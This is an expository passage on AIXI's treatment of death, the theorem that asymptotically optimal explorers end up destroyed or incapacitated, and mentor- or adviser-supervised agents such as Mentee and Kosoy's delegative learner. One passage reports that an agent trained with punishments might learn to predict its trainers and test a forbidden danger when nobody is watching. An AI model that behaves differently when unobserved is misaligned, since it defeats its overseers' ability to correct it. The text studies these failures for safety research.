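In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI cannot properly represent its own death. Its hypotheses are programs that send it percepts, and none of them includes the agent itself. If someone built AIXI and it considered dropping an anvil on its own hardware, it might predict that it would still see the laboratory afterwards, or see it more clearly with the dirty camera lens gone.

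In the standard definition of AIXI, the mixture includes programs that stop sending percepts, and AIXI gives zero value to the time after they stop. The claim that death lies outside AIXI's hypotheses is therefore wrong if taken literally. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses these programs as a possible addition to the theory and accepts that they are easy to define. The more serious objection is that they would have too little weight. A program that reproduces the agent's history and then halts needs a rule for halting, which nothing in the history supports, and some shorter program reproduces the same history and continues. Bensinger compares predicting the end of a sequence with expecting the word "pineapple" after the numbers 6, 4 and 2.

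The theorem about safe twins partly supports him, because surviving a risk always makes death seem less likely. But an agent can avoid an unlikely death if it has enough to lose. If a rule ending all percepts when the anvil falls takes 20 bits, AIXI gives this outcome a probability of about one in a million. An agent that earns 1/2 per cycle and has $2^{32}$ cycles left would then lose about 2,048 in expected reward by dropping the anvil. With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.99$, its whole future is worth only 50, and the expected loss is 0.00005, which almost any gain would outweigh. Even the long-lived agent is not reliably safe, because a rule that pays a reward of 1 forever after the anvil falls takes about as many bits and would roughly cancel the expected loss.

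AIXI may not need a special rule for death, though. A program that simulates the laboratory, including the camera and its cable, will predict a blank signal once the anvil has crushed them. If the reward is also 0 from then on, this has the same value as death. One commenter on Bensinger's post imagined a single AIXI agent running on several machines in different places. By experimenting, the agent could discover that destroying a machine ends its observations and influence there, and then generalise to the destruction of all the machines. Another commenter doubted that the agent would care about losing a machine, but it would if it had learned that it earns less reward without one. Bensinger wrote elsewhere in the comments that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death.

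His objection is stronger for damage that doesn't kill. AIXI's formula assumes that every future action will maximise expected reward given the agent's true history. An anvil that left the agent running with a corrupted memory would break this assumption, and semimeasure loss can't represent such damage. AIXI is incomputable, so no program in its class exactly describes AIXI, let alone a damaged AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites AIXI's failure when embedded in its environment as one reason for developing a different framework.

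*The Problem with AIXI* also considers training the agent with small punishments as it approaches a danger. The agent would then learn to predict when its trainers will punish it rather than what would kill it. It would have no reason to avoid a danger its trainers hadn't noticed, and it might test whether a cliff is still off limits when nobody is watching.

### Missing probability as ignorance

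Wyeth and Hutter question whether semimeasure loss has much to do with death, and know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program in the mixture may stop producing percepts because it is a defective predictor. On this view, the missing probability represents something the agent doesn't know.

An agent that is ignorant in this sense has a whole set of possible probability distributions instead of one. Each distribution in the set assigns the missing probability to possible futures in a different way. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

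$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db,$$

where $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the probability that $\nu$ guarantees for a utility of at least $b$. For bounded utilities, the result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

Suppose the only possible utilities are 4 and 10, and the mixture gives probability 0.3 to 4 and 0.5 to 10, so 0.2 is missing. The utility is certain to be at least 4, which contributes 4 to the Choquet integral. The probability of gaining the other 6 units is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5, so they contribute $0.5\cdot6=3$. The Choquet value is therefore 7, the same as if the missing 0.2 went to the worse outcome. If the missing probability instead means death with utility 0, the value is $0.5\cdot10+0.3\cdot4=6.2$.

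If 0 were also a possible utility, the worst case would assign the missing 0.2 to it, and the Choquet value would also be 6.2. This is why the two interpretations agree for the standard AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two give the same value whenever rewards are never negative and can be 0.

The Choquet value removes the problem with the zero point. Subtracting a constant from every possible reward lowers the value of all policies equally, so it can't turn a cautious agent into a suicidal one. But the agent's behaviour now depends on the lowest reward the interface allows. In the environment with the safe and the risky action, suppose 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. The Choquet value assumes the worst possible outcome for missing probability, which here is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The risky policy then has a value of 4/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe one. If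 the designers add 0 to the possible rewards, the risky policy's value falls to 2/3 and the agent prefers the safe policy, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An alternative is Solomonoff's normalisation, which roughly means ignoring the programs that have stopped and rescaling the predictions of the others. An agent that used it would never expect its percepts to end. The Choquet value does have the technical advantage that programs can approximate it from below under fairly general conditions. This is no longer true in general if death counts as 0 and some rewards are negative.

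### Curiosity and destruction

An agent needs to avoid trying things that might kill it, however it values death. This conflicts with asymptotic optimality, which many researchers have tried to guarantee by making agents explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if the true environment meets one condition, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

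This condition is called the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value, scaled in the same way, must eventually stay below some bound less than 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive nearly maximal rewards for most of its effective horizon. For example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise keeps the value at or below 0.75.

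The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose that an agent often comes to the edge of a cliff, and that each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it. If it jumps only a finite number of times, say five, there is a second environment that is identical until the sixth jump and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes the sixth jump, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second environment, jumping would have a value of 1 each time the agent came to the edge after that, but its actual value stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must keep jumping, and after 459 jumps its chance of having survived is 1%.

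The same argument applies to each step of a longer plan. If the agent completes the first $k-1$ steps infinitely often, the second environment can have heaven behind step $k$, so the agent must complete that step infinitely often too.

In its general form, the theorem applies to any event, including destruction. With probability one, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or loses access to it. An agent has access to an event if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The same result holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, except that access requires the situation to recur in a positive share of all cycles.

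"Incapacitated" can be a strong word for losing access to destruction. If the cliff were the only danger, an agent fenced off from it would meet the definition. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. They argue that it does suit an advanced agent in the real world, where so many ordinary objects can be deadly that an agent without access to any of them would lose most of its abilities. They mention that psychiatric hospitals have to treat even pens as dangerous.

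The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, so for complicated dangers it may be as irrelevant to a life of $2^{32}$ cycles as the positive theorems are. Lattimore and Hutter's burst agent is as unlikely to carry out a fatal plan of 29 exact steps as to open the lock that takes 29 presses. Simple dangers are much more urgent. Inq presses an untried button within a few cycles if it expects to learn enough from it. AIQI falls outside the theorem because its guarantee allows a small permanent loss, but it takes random actions at a fixed rate. With two buttons and an exploration rate of 0.0001, it presses a deadly button by chance after 5.6 hours on average.

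The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* describes a Bayesian agent that explores at first and then stops. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to its giving 0 forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it in cycle 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to at least 102/103. Trying it again then has a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. The agent might miss a permanent reward of 1, but an agent that kept testing every such possibility would also keep testing the cliff.

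Researchers often avoid the conflict by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption may have misled the field, because an exploration method designed for a harmless world can fail catastrophically in a dangerous one.

### Exploring with a mentor

In the discussion of Bensinger's post, one parent remarked that his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago without adults watching over them. Several researchers have designed agents that rely on similar supervision. These agents have a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, usually that they will do at least about as well as a mentor.

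Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee decides when to explore in much the same way as Inq, but a mentor chooses every exploratory action. For every $m$, Mentee therefore calculates how much it would expect to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor chose the actions for the next $m$ cycles.

The guarantee requires a bounded effective horizon and a mentor whose policy is among those that Mentee considers possible. The probability of handing over then goes to zero, and with probability one

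$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\Big)\ge 0.$$

Like Inq's probability of exploring, the probability of handing over to the mentor goes to zero because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do. It then follows a different policy only if it expects that policy to do at least as well.

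This guarantee doesn't ensure survival. It compares the two policies from Mentee's own history, so if Mentee has already fallen off the cliff, it only has to do as well as the mentor would from the bottom. The mentor makes exploration as safe as the mentor's own judgement, but Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own predictions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a mentor who could recognise every dangerous action in time would do better to veto those actions. Their design is meant for mentors who avoid some dangers without being able to recognise them.

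An approximation of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 in every later cycle. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let its mentor choose about 7% of its actions.

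The result illustrates the theorem well, but it is weak evidence about harder problems. The grid had only 100 cells, the mentor knew all the traps, and Mentee knew the general form of the mentor's policy in advance. The other agents planned only six steps ahead, so they were not truly asymptotically optimal.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a stronger kind of guarantee for a much smaller class of environments. Her agent has low regret even when the environment contains traps. The true environment must be one of $N$ Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. In each cycle, the agent either acts itself or delegates the action to an adviser and watches what the adviser does.

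The adviser must be what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some fixed $\epsilon$. A sane adviser can still perform poorly, so an agent that always delegated could have high regret. For example, choosing arms at random counts as sane in a bandit, where no action is dangerous.

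The algorithm adds a safety check to Thompson sampling:

1. As usual in Thompson sampling, the agent draws one of the $N$ hypotheses and plans to follow its best policy for a fixed number of cycles.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still in play. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it.
3. If not, the agent delegates.
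4. After each cycle, it updates its weights and permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

In HeavenHell, where the first action determines all rewards, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane adviser opens the right door, and its choice also reveals which environment the agent is in.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and values scaled to the same range, Kosoy's bound on the regret in each of the $N$ environments is

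$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\bar t$ measures the loss from a mistake the agent can recover from. The bound goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the regret grows more slowly than the horizon.

Suppose the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is $2^{32}$ cycles, there are two hypotheses and two actions, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\bar t$ is 1. Leaving out $C$, the regret bound is 2.2% of the maximum value. By Kosoy's second bound, the probability that the agent delegates more than 100,000 times, or for more than 28 hours of the adviser's time, is at most about 6%. But with more than 19 hypotheses, the regret bound exceeds the maximum value and so guarantees nothing. With $2^{32768}$ possible pictures as actions, the factor $|A|^{1/4}$ alone is $2^{8192}$. The agent is also designed for one value of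 $\gamma$, so the bound does not describe a single agent as its horizon grows.

Cohen and colleagues could not use this method for Mentee. Kosoy's agent learns which actions are safe in each state, but in a general environment no state recurs, so the agent would have to generalise from what the mentor did in other situations.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when such generalisation is possible. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of survival. It may ask a mentor for help, but only a limited number of times. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go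 to zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the standard model, which has no catastrophes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires the agent's total regret over its whole life to go to zero as that life gets longer. This is stricter than the usual requirement that the average loss per round go to zero, and it is needed because a small average loss can still include a high risk of death. An agent that runs one more chance in a million of catastrophe per cycle than its mentor has a tiny average loss, but its chance of surviving $2^{32}$ cycles is at most $e^{-4295}$. To meet the stricter requirement over a life of that length, the average extra risk per cycle would have to be far below one in four billion.
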